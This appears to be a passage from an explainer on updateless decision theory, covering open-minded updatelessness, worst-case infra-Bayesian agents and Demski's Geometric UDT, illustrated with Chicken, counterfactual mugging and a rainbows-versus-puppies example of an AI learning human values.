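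The more serious objection is that other agents may not follow the same policy. Suppose the other player in Chicken is a short program whose code the agent can read. Working out that the program always plays Hawk is pure computation. An agent that accepts the result swerves and gets 1, so whoever wrote the program gained by making it inflexible and easy to read. The policy would be safe if everyone declined to exploit other players' thinking in this way, but each player can gain by being the exception. Binding oneself doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent would have to choose a commitment before thinking much about the other players. Supporters of the policy can accept these losses in exchange for being able to think freely, but whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many such opponents there are.

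### Possibilities the agent had never thought of

So far, the agent has assigned some probability to everything that might happen. In practice, people overlook some possibilities. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, studies trees that grow over time in ways the agent can't model accurately in advance. A plan made at the start can't prescribe an act for a branch that the tree doesn't yet include.

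Macé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of updateless agent. A closed-minded one ignores new possibilities and sticks to its original plan. This may not even make sense, for example if it discovers a rule of the game that forbids its planned move. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. From then on it follows the plan that is best by that revised prior, among the plans that fit what it has already done. This isn't conditionalisation, since the agent doesn't revise its prior to fit what it has observed. It only makes room for something it hadn't considered. (The name comes from "open-minded Bayesianism", a theory of how to add hypotheses to a set of beliefs. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether such beliefs converge on the truth.)

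Suppose the agent in Chicken has never thought of crazy players. It believes that the other player is a predictor, so it plans to play Hawk whatever she does and expects her to swerve. She plays Hawk. The agent then considers for the first time that she might be crazy, and it decides that it should have given this a probability of 1/4 from the start.

| Plan | Predictor (3/4) | Crazy player (1/4) | Expected utility |
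|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to Hawk | 3 | −10 | −0.25 |
| Swerve after thinking of crazy players | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The open-minded agent swerves. A predictor can exploit this by playing Hawk, because she foresees that the agent will then think of crazy players and swerve. The agent gets 1 against her, where a closed-minded agent would get 3. Macé and colleagues also define a version that can't be exploited, which returns to its old plan whenever open-mindedness would let somebody exploit it. In this game it plays Hawk. They prefer the exploitable version, and the table supports this preference. Under the revised prior, swerving on average loses the agent 1.5 against predictors and gains it 2.75 against crazy players.

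A reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up nothing when judged by the prior it thinks it should have had. This is a good reply for an agent that trusts its revised prior more than its old one. But they acknowledged that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to close its mind, because staying open may take too much computation or lead it to beliefs or desires it now rejects, or because other agents may find a fixed plan easier to predict and so more credible.

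They leave open how to set the revised prior. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If an agent thought one type of opponent three times as likely as another, then becomes aware of a third type and gives it probability 0.2, the first two get 0.6 and 0.2. The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that this can't be a general rule, since becoming aware of the third type may be a reason to change one's mind about the other two. People may also discover better principles for choosing priors. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, uses the term broadly for approaches that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

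### Bargaining between hypotheses

Some approaches do not rely on a single prior. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the agent considers a set of possible environments, rates each policy by its expected value in the worst of them, and revises the set as it observes more. Suppose an agent in Chicken considers it possible that the probability of a crazy player is anywhere between 0.05 and 0.25. In the worst case, always playing Hawk is worth −0.25 and responding is worth 1, so the agent responds. It never crashes, but every predictor takes advantage of it.

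Demski instead proposes treating the choice as a bargain between the possibilities. He illustrates this with a mugger who approaches the agent five times about the same coin flip. The agent has 500 whichever way the coin lands, and it chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of its final wealth in the two outcomes rather than the average.

| Times it pays | Wealth if the coin favoured it | Wealth if it didn't | Product |
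|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

It pays twice and then stops, where an agent that maximised the average would pay all five times and ruin itself on one side.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) develops this into a decision rule (UDT is updateless decision theory). The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out a fallback for each, which is the payoff it would expect under that hypothesis if it updated and chose afresh. It then picks the plan that maximises the product, across hypotheses, of its gains over the fallback, which game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution.

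Demski's example is a powerful AI system that does not yet know whether people value rainbows or puppies. Its prior gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and it will soon learn which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In an awkward version of the problem, the total value under each hypothesis also includes the value of what the system would have made if the other had been true. Demski thinks this version is hard to rule out, since somebody might value what happens in simulations or in mathematical descriptions of other worlds.

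| Plan | Only the actual world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, an updateless system learns what people value and makes it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. The bargaining rule prevents this because it in effect rejects any plan that scores below the fallback under either hypothesis. The fallback, making what people value, scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would raise the first score to 200 but lower the second to 0, so the system stays with the fallback.

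When both hypotheses can gain, the bargaining rule favors a balance between their gains. Suppose three deals would add 0, 10 or 25 to what the puppy hypothesis gets, and 80, 40 or 20 to what the rainbow hypothesis gets. An updateless agent with even odds picks the first deal, which has the largest total. The bargaining rule picks the third, which has the largest product (500, compared with 0 and 400). By the complete class theorem, the chosen plan is still best under some prior, but that prior need not be the agent's own.

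The results depend on how the agent divides its prior. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying the counterfactual mugger yields a gain of 4,950 under it, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying only loses 100 under heads, so the agent refuses. The rule also fails when any gain under one hypothesis is a loss under another. The product of the gains is then never above zero, so the agent sees no advantage even in a deal that would help under every other hypothesis. Demski suggests that a deal might need support from only a large enough coalition of hypotheses. A commenter added that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule must exclude plans that leave hypotheses worse off than the fallback.

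Another commenter questioned whether the rainbow example needs a remedy, arguing that if both hypotheses count both worlds, the system should make rainbows whichever world it is in, because they take fewer resources. Demski agrees, provided that even odds on rainbows and puppies are the best description of what people want. If people have definite values that the system hasn't yet discovered, he would rather it do well by those values, whichever they turn out to be, than maximise an average over its first guesses.
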